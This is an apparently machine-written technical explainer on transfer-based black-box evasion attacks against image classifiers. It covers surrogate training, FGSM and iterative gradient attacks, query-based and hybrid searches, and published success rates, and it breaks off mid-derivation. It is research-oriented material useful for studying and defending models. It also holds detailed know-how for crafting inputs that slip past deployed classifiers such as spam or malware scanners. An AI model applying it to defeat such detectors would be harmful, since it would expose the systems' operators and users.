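# Non-adaptive black-box evasion attacks: fooling a model through a local surrogate trained on the same data distribution

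## What is a non-adaptive black-box attack, and how does it run?

A non-adaptive black-box attack is a method for making a machine-learning model misclassify inputs when the attacker can neither see inside the model nor test inputs on it. The attacker trains a separate model on the same kind of data that the owner used to train the target model, computes small changes to inputs that make the separate model misclassify them, and then submits the changed inputs to the target. The attacker learns whether they fool the target only after submitting them, if at all.

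The model under attack is called the target model, and the attacker's own model is called the surrogate model. An input computed on the surrogate transfers if it also fools the target. The method's success depends on how often this happens.

Attempts to evade trained classifiers are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. According to NIST, two groups independently discovered an effective, general gradient-based method in 2013.

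A demonstration in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduces nearly every idea behind the attack. The researchers printed a photograph of a washing machine and pointed a phone at it, and an image-recognition app labelled the print "washer". They then printed altered copies, which the app mislabelled, even though they had made the alterations without access to the app's model. They did not run detailed experiments on how often printed images that fool one model also fool another.

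### From a photograph to a wrong label

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, typically three colour values between 0 and 255 for each pixel. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, computes a score for every label in a fixed set ("washer", "toaster", "sled dog"), and outputs the label with the highest score. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that determine the scores each photograph gets.

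To find good parameters, the owner needs a measure of error. This is the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on an input whose true label is known. For neural networks the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

If the app gives "washer" a probability of 90% for the clean photograph, its loss is about 0.1. At 1%, the loss would be about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters over many labelled photographs to reduce the loss.

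An attacker uses the same method but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the photograph to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry for each number in the photograph. The sign of an entry shows whether raising or lowering that colour value increases the loss, and its size shows how fast the loss changes. Computing the input gradient takes little compute because backpropagation, the procedure that computes the derivatives for the parameters during training, also computes them for the input.

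Small changes made without the gradient have little effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that random noise with an average of zero has, on average, no component along any fixed direction. Some of the noise raises the loss and some lowers it, and in many cases the net effect is close to zero. A change that follows the gradient moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

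The attack produces an adversarial example, which is an input changed within a set limit so that a model misclassifies it. Kurakin and colleagues use the term more loosely, for every image their procedure produces, including those the model still labels correctly. Many experimenters do the same when they count successes.

Since the attacker touches only the input, and only once the model is in use, this is an evasion attack. (An attacker who tampers with the training data instead mounts a poisoning attack, which is a different subject.)

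The set limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. Without one the task would be trivial, since anybody can get a washing machine mislabelled by swapping the photograph for one of a dog. In work on images the budget usually caps the change to each single pixel value. In symbols, with x for the original and x̃ for the altered input,

‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the ℓ∞ norm on the left is simply the largest change to any one entry. Kurakin and colleagues kept to ε ≤ 16 on the scale from 0 to 255 in most of their experiments, because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. Ten years later Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, still use 16/255 as the common setting. Outside images a cap per pixel makes no sense and the budget takes other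 forms. A spammer, for instance, can change only so many words before the message stops selling anything.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "toaster" for the washing machine. Targeted attacks can be much harder. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has so many closely related classes that an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues found such mistakes uninteresting, so they also tried a targeted attack that aims for the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the image.

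All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the input gradient, which requires the model's parameters. An attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. The makers of phone apps, spam filters and malware scanners do not normally release their models' parameters.

### The setting, written out

The formal account most useful here comes from an appendix to Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a paper chiefly about a defence. They describe the target as the output of a randomised training procedure:

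h ← train(H, X_train, Y_train, r)

H is the architecture, the layout of the model before training sets its parameters. X_train and Y_train are the training inputs and their true labels, which the owner samples from a data distribution D. The distribution describes which inputs and labels occur in the world and how often. For the phone app, you can think of D as the pool of labelled photographs from which its maker's collection came. The randomness of the training run is r, and the trained model is h.

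The trained model depends on the randomness r. Training starts from random weights, and many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, so two runs of the same code on the same photographs generally end with different parameters. Someone who knew everything about the owner's training run except r would therefore still not have h and could not compute the target's input gradient.

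So the attacker makes a substitute. They sample their own inputs and labels X′ and Y′ from D, choose an architecture H′ and a training procedure train′, and produce a surrogate:

h′ ← train′(H′, X′, Y′, r′)

Every parameter of h′ is in the attacker's hands, which means that any white-box method works on it. The attacker runs one, collects the altered inputs, and submits them to h. Tramèr and colleagues measure success as the target's error rate on m such inputs:

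(1/m) · Σᵢ 1[h(x̃ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here h(x̃ᵢ) is the label the target gives to the i-th altered input, yᵢ is the true label, and the bracket equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Researchers also call this number the transfer rate.

The attacker gets no feedback from the target during this procedure. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sort 164 published black-box attacks on image classifiers along four dimensions, which are query access, the detail of the target's answers, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. They define query access as the ability to query the target before sending the final input, so the submission itself does not count. They call the setting without such access the most challenging. Their example is a malware author who wants to get past a victim's scanner but has only one-way communication with it, through the victim. Tramèr and colleagues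 mention a self-driving car, whose image classifier sits deep inside a larger system and may offer outsiders no interface. Attackers who do get answers can use them to estimate the target's gradient or improve the surrogate.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, recommend that an attacker who wants the surrogate to imitate the target train it on the labels the target assigns, including its mistakes, when those labels are available. A non-adaptive attacker gets no feedback from the target and has only the true labels. The surrogate therefore learns the same task as the target, and any further similarity between the two models is a by-product.

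### Two definitions of the same attacker

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a survey by Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), defines a non-adaptive black-box attacker as one who has access only to the distribution of the target's training data. The attacker chooses an architecture and training procedure without knowing the target's, then trains a local model on samples from that distribution. The attacker uses white-box methods to create adversarial examples against the local model and then applies them to the target.

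Tramèr and colleagues call their attacker "non-interactive", and the procedure is the same. But in their Definition 3 the attacker also gets the target's training procedure and architecture. They want to know whether a defence survives an attacker who is aware of it, and the defences they study change how the owner trains the model, so an attacker has to know the training procedure to know the defence.

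Tramèr and colleagues' attacker knows more than Chakraborty and colleagues' attacker, and can do anything the latter can by ignoring the extra knowledge. A defence that holds against the better-informed attacker therefore also holds against the other. But a successful attack by the better-informed attacker does not show that someone with only the data distribution would have succeeded.

A second discrepancy is between the definition in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and the paper's own experiments. Definition 3 lets the attacker sample from the distribution, but in the experiments the surrogates train on the target's own training set. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge this and describe these attackers as "slightly *stronger*" than the definition. Whether the advantage is slight is an empirical question that the definition doesn't settle. A surrogate trained on the same photographs as the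 target shares whatever the target learned that is peculiar to that collection, unlike one trained on a fresh sample. The definition also gives the attacker the target's architecture, but the experiments made little use of this. The surrogate always had a different architecture from the target's, which the paper reports made the attack stronger against models with a certain kind of defence.

Biggio and colleagues had described this kind of attacker years before either definition, calling it "limited knowledge". Their attacker knows neither the trained classifier nor its training data, and collects a surrogate dataset from the same underlying distribution, for instance by recording network traffic or by gathering spam and legitimate mail from another source. The attacker does know the type of classifier and its feature representation, which is how the system turns an email or a file into numbers.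 Knowing the representation adds little for photographs, since pixels are already numbers, but the owner of a malware scanner may guard it more closely than anything else. Neither of the later definitions mentions the feature representation.

Those definitions also don't limit how many samples the attacker may draw or specify how an outsider would get them. Biggio and colleagues vary the amount of surrogate data in their experiments. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) illustrates the difficulty of obtaining suitable data with botnet detection, where a realistic dataset contains a few samples of botnet traffic among thousands of harmless ones. An attacker who collects such a dataset can't check that its proportions match the victim's. The assumption that the attacker can sample from D is therefore an idealisation, and a generous one in some fields.

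The terminology varies. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the report on a 2017 contest between attacks and defences, uses the term "black box without probing". Wang and colleagues say "transfer-based attack" and call the target the victim model. NIST describes black-box evasion mostly in terms of querying the model. It lists access to data distributed like the training data among the usual assumptions of gray-box attacks, which fall between black-box and white-box, and covers transfer under a separate heading.

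"Adaptive" has a second meaning in the literature on defences, where an adaptive attack is one tailored to a known defence. Tramèr and colleagues' attacker knows how the owner trained the target, so they can be adaptive in that sense. They are still non-adaptive in the sense used here, because they never receive an answer from the target.

### Train, craft, submit

The first stage is ordinary machine learning. The attacker gathers labelled data, picks an architecture and trains a surrogate until it classifies well, all without using the target model. According to the competition report, the attacker may train on the target's own dataset or on another dataset from the same distribution, and adversarial examples made on the surrogate then "have a good chance of fooling an unknown target model". The share that transfers ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, according to the same report,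 depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

The second stage is a white-box attack on the surrogate. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Its logic takes three lines. Write L′ for the surrogate's loss and η for the change to the input. If the change is small, the loss responds almost linearly:

L′(x + η, y) ≈ L′(x, y) + η · ∇ₓL′(x, y)

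The attacker wants the last term as large as possible while no entry of η exceeds ε in size. Because the term is a sum with one summand per entry, each entry can be settled on its own, and the best choice is always the full budget, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. This gives

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL′(x, y))

where sign replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1 (or by 0, if the entry is exactly 0). In the linear approximation the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. FGSM discards the sizes of those entries and keeps only their signs. That looks wasteful, but under a budget that treats all pixels alike it is the optimal thing to do. For the washing machine at ε = 16, it makes every colour value 16 steps brighter or 16 steps darker, followed by a correction for values that would leave the range from 0 to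 255.

The method needs a single gradient and is fast. It is also crude, because the loss of a neural network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at the original photograph can be a poor guide 16 steps away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore proposed in 2016 to take many small steps and to recompute the gradient after each. This is the iterated version, I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method:

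x̃₀ = x

x̃ₜ₊₁ = Clip{ x̃ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL′(x̃ₜ, y)) }

The step size α is a fraction of the budget. After every step, the Clip operation keeps each pixel value between x − ε and x + ε and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so that each pixel value changed by at most 1 per step, and their rule gives 20 steps for ε = 16. Wang and colleagues take 10 steps of 1.6/255, which add up to the budget of 16/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a closely related method that starts at a random point within the budget instead of at x.

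Both methods turn into targeted attacks with one change. The attacker puts the desired label in place of the true one and reverses the sign in front of the step, so that the loss for "toaster" falls:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL′(x, y_toaster))

I-FGSM fools the surrogate far more often than FGSM does, but this advantage does not carry over to the target. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples for 1,000 images on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and tested them on that network and on others. Against the ResNet-50 itself, I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of the images and FGSM on 49.2%. Against VGG-16, a network of a different design, I-FGSM succeeded on 36.5% and FGSM on 54.6%. Against a vision transformer, whose design differs even more, the rates were 7.5% and 11.9%. FGSM did better on all seven of the other undefended networks. Tramèr and colleagues had already summarised earlier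 work with the same finding. Taking many steps on the surrogate evidently exploits details specific to it, so an attacker's success rate on the surrogate is a poor predictor of the success rate on the target.

Biggio and colleagues had identified a related danger in 2013. Following the gradient can lead to a region with hardly any real data. The surrogate's scores mean little there because training barely constrained them, and the target's scores may be quite different. They added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples, which keeps the search in areas where the surrogate is a more reliable stand-in for the target. Because this makes the search less direct, the attacker may need to change more of the input to reach the same score.

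In the third stage, the attacker submits the results to the target. The attacker gets no answer in time to repair a failure, so it makes sense to keep modifying each input past the point where the surrogate's label barely flips. Biggio and colleagues argue for continuing until the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence, because a defender can block borderline cases by slightly shifting the decision threshold. A wide margin also helps against unknown differences between the surrogate and the target.

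The 2017 competition organised by Google Brain was close to a controlled run of the whole procedure. Entrants submitted programs that craft adversarial images. The organisers ran each program on their own images, passed the output to every defence that other teams had submitted, and ranked the attacks by how often they fooled a defence. The final used 5,000 images that the organisers had kept secret until then. The conditions were not fully controlled, because Tramèr and colleagues published their leading defence after the first development round, and anyone could then compute attacks on it directly.

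### A worked example with four features

The whole attack on a linear classifier can be done by hand. Suppose the input has four features, which can take any value, and there are two labels. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products, and answers "positive" if the sum is above 0 and "negative" otherwise.

Suppose the target has weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5). The attacker cannot see them, but has trained a surrogate on similar data and obtained (1.6, 1.3, −0.7, −0.4). The surrogate is a decent copy, since its first three weights have the right signs and roughly the right sizes, though the fourth has the wrong sign. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4) scores 1.3 on the target and 0.83 on the surrogate, so both models correctly classify it as positive.

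The attacker wants the model to output "negative", so they have to lower the score. In a linear model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, whatever the input. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input points opposite to the weights for a positive example, so FGSM subtracts ε from every feature with a positive weight and adds ε to every feature with a negative one. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact in this case, meaning that no other change within the budget lowers the score more. I-FGSM would reach the same point in smaller steps, because the signs of the gradient never change.

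With ε = 0.3 and the surrogate's weights as the guide, the attack does the following.

| Feature | Target weight | Surrogate weight | Change to the feature | Effect on the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.15 |

The surrogate's score falls by 0.3 × (1.6 + 1.3 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 1.2, from 0.83 to −0.37. The label flips, so as far as the attacker can tell, the attack has worked. The effects on the target, shown in the last column, add up to −1.05, so its score falls from 1.3 to 0.25. The target still outputs "positive", so the example has not transferred.

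A white-box attacker with the same budget would have narrowly succeeded. Knowing the target's real weights, they would have lowered the fourth feature instead of raising it. The score would have fallen by 0.3 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.35, to −0.05.

At ε = 0.4 the transferred attack also succeeds, lowering the target's score by 1.4 to −0.1. It lowers the score by 3.5 per unit of budget, compared with 4.5 for the white-box attack, so it achieves 78% of the white-box effect. Flipping the target's prediction takes a budget of about 0.29 with the white-box attack and about 0.37 with the transferred attack. The surrogate's prediction flips at about 0.21, so an attack can fool the surrogate at budgets too small to fool the target.

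The missing 22% comes entirely from the fourth feature, where the surrogate has the wrong sign. The surrogate's errors in magnitude, such as 1.3 where the target has 1 or 1.6 where it has 2, don't weaken the attack because FGSM uses only signs. A wrong sign loses twice the feature's weight, because the attacker raises the score by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 0.5. If q is the share of the target's total absolute weight that sits on features with the wrong sign, the transferred attack achieves 1 − 2q of the white-box effect. Here q is 0.5/4.5, or one ninth. If q were one half, the attack would have no effect, and above one half it would make the target more confident in the correct label.

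Budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 are very large compared with features of 0.1 to 0.5, and anyone would notice the change. They have to be this large only because the example has four features. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget per feature, the shift in score grows with the number of features. With a thousand times as many features, the same average weight and the same starting score, a thousandth of the budget would be enough. An image has hundreds of thousands of colour values. On much smaller images, they report that a white-box FGSM attack with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate of a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. By the arithmetic above, a transferred attack would lose a fraction 2q of its effect on the score, however many features there are.

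Neural networks are not linear, so q has no single value for them, because the input gradient differs from one image to the next. Attacks still tend to weaken when transferred. Tramèr and colleagues trained several small networks of different designs on handwritten digits and applied FGSM to each, once with the network's own gradients and once with those of the others. A fully connected network misclassified 92.4% of the images computed with its own gradients, and between 61.3% and 74.1% of those computed with another network's. For one of the convolutional networks, a type built for images, the figure fell from 81.8% to between 40.2% and 59.4%. In one pairing, the transferred images fooled the target slightly more often than the white-box ones, 85.9% against 85.0%. This could not happen with a linear model, but it can here because a single FGSM step is not the strongest white-box attack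 on a curved loss. The surrogates were trained on the target's own training set, so these figures describe a better-equipped attacker than either definition allows.

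## How does it differ from an attack that can query the target?

In the worked example with four features, the attack failed at a budget of 0.3 because the surrogate had the wrong sign for the fourth feature, and the attacker could not detect the error without querying the target. An attacker who can query the target can find the correct sign with two queries. The original input scores 1.3, and the same input with the fourth feature raised from 0.4 to 0.5 scores 1.35. The target's weight on that feature is therefore positive, so the attacker should lower the feature instead of raising it. With this correction, the attack succeeds at the same budget.

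Real systems are usually harder to attack. Many return only a label, each query may cost money or attract attention, and a neural network has no fixed weight for each input feature that an attacker could read off. Queries still let the attacker find errors in the surrogate before the final submission, or do without a surrogate.

### Adaptive and strict attackers

Tramèr and colleagues define both a non-interactive attacker and an interactive one. The interactive attacker can submit any input to the target, whether or not it looks like real data, and receives the label the target assigns. They can choose each query based on earlier answers. Both attackers know the target's architecture and training procedure but not its parameters.

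Chakraborty and colleagues' "adaptive" attacker can also query the target, but knows nothing about how the owner trained it. Their definition requires the attacker to train a surrogate on the target's answers. Tramèr and colleagues don't specify how the attacker uses the answers, so their definition also covers attackers who never build a surrogate.

Chakraborty and colleagues add a "strict" black-box attacker, who can collect pairs of inputs and outputs from the target but cannot choose the inputs. For example, the attacker might see which messages in a shared mailbox end up in the spam folder but be unable to send test messages. This attacker may also lack the training distribution. Chakraborty and colleagues expect the approach to work mainly with a large set of pairs.

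The adaptive and strict attackers have been compared to two standard attackers in cryptography, who try to break an encryption system without knowing its secret key. The adaptive attacker is like one in a chosen-plaintext attack, who picks messages and sees how the system encrypts them. The strict attacker is like one in a known-plaintext attack, who has some messages and their encrypted versions but did not choose the messages. The model's parameters correspond to the key.

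The comparison with cryptography has no obvious counterpart for the non-adaptive attacker. An attacker who builds a copy of a good cipher machine and sets it to a random key learns nothing about the key in the target's machine. But two classifiers trained by different people on the same distribution have a lot in common because both fit the same task, and the non-adaptive attack depends entirely on this similarity.

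Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) point out in *Beware the Black-Box* that a classifier that withstands a white-box attack may still be vulnerable to a black-box one. This is another difference from cryptography, where cryptographers treat black-box attacks as strictly weaker, so a system that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones. Some defences for classifiers make the model's gradient useless, so FGSM and similar methods fail when run on the target itself, while black-box attacks may still work. A white-box attacker could also train a surrogate, so having the parameters is never a disadvantage, but the failure of one white-box attack does not show that black-box attacks will fail too.

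### Training the surrogate on the target's labels

The best-known adaptive attack is one that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017. As Mahmood and colleagues describe it, the target returns only labels, and the attack runs in rounds:

1. The attacker submits a set of inputs to the target and records the labels.
2. They train a surrogate on these inputs with the target's labels, discarding any true labels they had.
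3. They use the surrogate to make an altered copy of every input and add the copies to the set.
4. They return to the first step with the larger set.

The rule for the copies resembles FGSM:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ s_k(x))

Here k is the label the target returned for x, s_k is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is the step size. The attacker uses the copies to probe the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. After the last round, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the results, as a non-adaptive attacker would.

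Each round doubles the set. Mahmood and colleagues used four rounds in their experiments, and their strongest attacker started with all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. By the rule above, that attacker needs labels for 400,000 inputs. The original attack started with far less, about 0.3% of the training data according to *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks.

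The surrogate also learns the target's mistakes. If the target mislabels a certain truck as a car, the surrogate learns to do the same. The attacker hopes that the two models will then agree on more of the adversarial examples.

Relabelling the target's own training images may add little, though, since networks tend to label those correctly. One defended network that Mahmood and colleagues built classified 98.87% of its training images correctly but only 62.65% of the test images. The target's labels are more informative for inputs outside the training set, and most informative for the altered copies. A non-adaptive attacker can make such copies too, but has to assume that each keeps the label of its original, and so learns nothing from them about where the target's boundary between two classes lies.

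### Searching without a surrogate

Queries can also replace the surrogate altogether. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its input gradient numerically, as in the example at the start of this section. For the i-th entry of the input,

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

where f is the target's score for a label, δ is a small number, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. One gradient takes two queries per entry. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, that makes 301,056 queries, and an iterative attack needs many gradients. The first attack of this type, ZOO, used over 2 million queries per ImageNet example on average, as Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, report.

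Later methods need far fewer queries. Some change all pixels at once in random directions and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. Others, such as the Square attack, don't use gradients. The Square attack changes the colour of randomly placed squares within the perturbation budget and keeps each change that brings the target closer to an error. In the results that Mahmood and Rathbun collected, it fooled a ResNet-50 on every image with an average of 73 queries. These attacks were untargeted and had a budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than the 16/255 that studies of transfer attacks usually allow.

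If the target returns only labels, the attacker can learn which small changes help only near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label. So the attacker first finds the boundary. In the four-feature example, they could lower the first feature from 0.5 to −0.5, see that the label is now "negative", and then repeatedly halve the interval in which it flips. After seven halvings, they have an input that is only just negative. If raising the fourth feature by 0.1 turns the label positive again, that feature's weight is positive. This takes nine queries instead of two.

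HopSkipJump, an attack on image classifiers, uses the same idea. It starts from a heavily altered image that the target mislabels and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary. There it tries small random changes, records which keep the label wrong, and averages them into an estimate of the best direction. RayS, a different search that also needs only labels, succeeded on 98.9% of images against the ImageNet network Inception v3, with an average of 748 queries. The Square attack, which uses the scores, needed 197 on the same network.

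These searches depend on consistent answers from the target. Mahmood and colleagues therefore left them out of their experiments, citing reports that such searches may do poorly against randomised models and that adding a little random noise to each input can be enough to disrupt them.

### Checking candidates, and hybrid attacks

The simplest use of a query is to test whether a finished adversarial example works, which takes one query per candidate and doesn't change the surrogate. Testing helps most when the transfer rate is low and the attacker doesn't mind which image succeeds. At a transfer rate of 3.4%, a single submission almost always fails, but 20 candidates would give about an even chance of at least one success if successes were independent. An attacker who can test the candidates privately needs to use only the one that works, while a non-adaptive attacker has to submit all 20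 for real.

The 3.4% comes from the hybrid attacks of Suya and colleagues. Their attacker runs PGD on the summed losses of several surrogates to compute an adversarial example, then submits it to the target. If it fools the target, the attacker moves on to the next image. If it fails, the attacker starts a query search from the failed example instead of from the original image, while staying within the budget around the original.

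Each attack was targeted and aimed for the wrong label that the model scored as least likely, which is a hard goal. The target model returned its full scores. The query searches were AutoZOOM and NES, which both estimate gradients from random directions.

| Images | Transfer rate | Search | Queries per success, from the original image | Queries per success, hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
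| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 82% |
| | | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 77% |
| | | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 69% |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32% |
| | | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | 23% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, part of the reduction in queries comes from candidates that transfer immediately and need only one query. On ImageNet hardly any do, so nearly all of the reduction comes from better starting points. A candidate that fails to transfer has evidently still moved some way towards the wrong label on the target, and the transfer rate does not measure this progress.

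Starting from the surrogates' candidates usually saved less than 4% of the queries when the target had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), even though the goal was now untargeted. On CIFAR-10, the saving rose to between 20% and 32% when the surrogates were adversarially trained too.

Suya and colleagues also considered using the surrogates' gradients to guide the search, but dropped the idea because those gradients were almost at right angles to the target's. This is odd, given how many CIFAR-10 examples transferred.

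The same experiments show how much a non-adaptive attacker gives up, since the transfer rate is the success rate they would have had on the same images, target and budget. The hybrid attacks succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on MNIST, 98% to almost 100% on CIFAR-10, and 98% to 100% on ImageNet. Without feedback, the attacker therefore lost roughly a third of the successes on small images and nearly all of them on ImageNet. The gap would be smaller for untargeted attacks. It might also be smaller with better crafting, because Suya and colleagues did not use already published techniques for improving transfer.

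Queries also help an attacker choose which images to attack first. When the goal was to produce any 10 adversarial examples from 100 ImageNet photographs, starting with the most promising images took over 70% fewer queries than attacking them in random order.

### Comparisons across papers

Mahmood and Rathbun conclude from their survey that transfer-based attacks succeed less often than the best query-based attacks. They cite results on CIFAR-10, where one transfer attack had a 74% success rate and RayS, a query-based attack, had a 99.8% success rate.

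The attack with the 74% success rate extends the one by Papernot and colleagues. The attacker holds between 1% and 100% of the target's training data, labels it by querying the target, and crafts the examples with a newer white-box method. For the 74%, the attacker had all of the training data. Both attackers in this comparison query the target, one to train a surrogate and the other to search for the boundary, so neither figure measures the success of a non-adaptive attacker.

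The two figures also come from separate papers, and Mahmood and Rathbun warn against comparing such figures directly. Some researchers count an attack as successful only if it stays within a perturbation budget or a query limit, and others require neither. For example, ZO-ADMM has a near-perfect reported success rate on an ImageNet network where the Square attack has 92.2%, but only the Square attack had to keep its change to the image under a set size.

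A test by Mahmood and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the queries. They attacked nine defences with both the adaptive attack and what they call a pure black-box attack, whose surrogate learns from the true labels. The pure attack is non-adaptive, but its attacker has the target's entire training set, which is more than the definition allows. The strongest adaptive attacker starts with the same data. Largely the same defences helped against both attacks. On CIFAR-10, the same two defences raised the share of adversarial examples that the model classified correctly by more than 25 percentage points against either attack. This suggests that a non-adaptive attack can serve as a first test of a defence, but it doesn't show how many more adversarial examples fooled the model because of the queries.

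Both of those defences can flag an input as adversarial instead of naming a class. The adaptive attackers left flagged inputs out of the surrogate's training set because the surrogate has no adversarial class. Mahmood and colleagues believe that losing this training data weakened the attack. A non-adaptive attacker's surrogate would be unaffected because its training doesn't depend on the target's answers.

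### The range of assumptions

Attackers differ in more than whether they can query. The 2023 taxonomy by Suya and colleagues breaks its four dimensions down as follows:

- **Query access:** none before the final submission, or some.
- **Feedback per query:** only the label, the scores of the top few labels, or the scores of all labels.
- **Quality of the attacker's data:** no overlap with the distribution of the target's training data, partial overlap, or complete overlap.
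- **Quantity of the attacker's data:** enough to train a useful model, or not.

Feedback matters only to attackers with query access, so the scheme has 24 combinations. The non-adaptive attacker defined by Chakraborty and colleagues has no query access, complete overlap and enough data. Many published attacks in this group use models that somebody else has already trained on similar data. Suya and colleagues count such attackers as having no data of their own, but rate the quality by the data used to train the borrowed model. The strict attacker has no clear place in the scheme, because they have the target's answers but cannot query it.

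Suya and colleagues knew of no published attack for half of the 24 combinations. Nobody had studied attackers who have plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because attackers can easily download many roughly similar images but can rarely sample from a company's private distribution.

They also found only one attack designed for targets that return the top few scores, although many commercial services do. They adapted the Square attack to a target that reveals only its highest score. The adapted attack performed much better than the existing one but mostly worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. More information should never hurt an attacker, so the result suggests that researchers had not yet worked out how to use it.

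Limits on queries vary just as much. An operator may cap the rate or charge for each query, and an attacker may send fewer queries to avoid suspicion. But an attacker who has the model in an encrypted enclave on their own hardware can query it without limit, though they cannot read its parameters.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Main cost | What the operator can see | Means of correcting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
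| Non-adaptive | Data from the training distribution | Collecting data, training a surrogate | The final inputs | None on the target; the attacker can only leave a wide margin on the surrogate |
| Strict | Inputs with the target's outputs, not of the attacker's choosing | Collecting enough pairs, training a surrogate | The final inputs, and perhaps traces of the collecting | Comparing the surrogate's outputs with the recorded ones |
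| Adaptive, training a surrogate | Some data and the target's labels | Up to hundreds of thousands of queries, training a surrogate | Large batches of inputs, many of them altered copies | Labelling new inputs and retraining |
| Adaptive, searching directly | An input to alter, and the target's scores or labels | From tens to millions of queries per example | Long runs of nearly identical inputs | Adjusting the input after each answer |
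| Hybrid | Surrogates and the target's scores | Surrogates, plus hundreds to tens of thousands of queries per example | One query if the candidate transfers, otherwise a long run | Testing the candidate, then searching from it |

The entries on what the operator can see follow from what each attacker has to send, and don't establish how often an operator would notice an attack. Suya and colleagues' work on hybrid attacks names exposure as one of the risks of querying, but measures an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs. A run of thousands of nearly identical photographs seems easy to spot for an operator who compares incoming inputs. A non-adaptive attacker sends only the adversarial example itself, and by the time the operator can examine it, the attack has already taken place.

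### Two meanings of "adaptive"

"Adaptive" can also mean tailored to a known defence, which doesn't require queries. Suppose the target's owner compresses every photograph before classifying it, hoping to remove small changes. An attacker who knows this can apply the same compression to the surrogate's inputs and compute adversarial examples that survive it.

Conversely, an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's labels may not know that the owner compresses photographs. The compression still affects the labels, so the surrogate learns some of its effect. This is what Mahmood and colleagues mean when they describe adaptive black-box attacks as tailored to the defence, although in their experiments the tailoring consists of querying. They also use "adaptive" for white-box attacks designed around a particular defence, which need no surrogate. When a paper reports that a defence survived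 an adaptive attack, the reader therefore has to check whether the attacker knew the defence, could query the target, or both.

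## Why does an input made to fool one model fool another?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on adversarial examples, describes two forms of transfer. A relatively large fraction of the examples computed on one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights. A relatively large fraction also fooled networks trained on a completely separate set of images. The non-adaptive attacker depends on this second form, because the surrogate and the target may have no training images in common. In that case, the cause of their shared failures must be the task, the data distribution or the way people train models.

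### The first-order account

The linear approximation behind FGSM applies to the target's loss as well. Write g for the target's input gradient at x and g′ for the surrogate's. A small change η raises the target's loss by about η · g, but the attacker cannot see g and follows g′ instead. Suppose the budget caps the overall length of the change (its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries) instead of the change to each pixel. The best small step on the surrogate then has length ε and points along g′:

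η = ε · g′ / ‖g′‖₂

The rise in the target's loss is then

ΔL ≈ ε · (g′ · g) / ‖g′‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · R

R = (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖₂ · ‖g‖₂)

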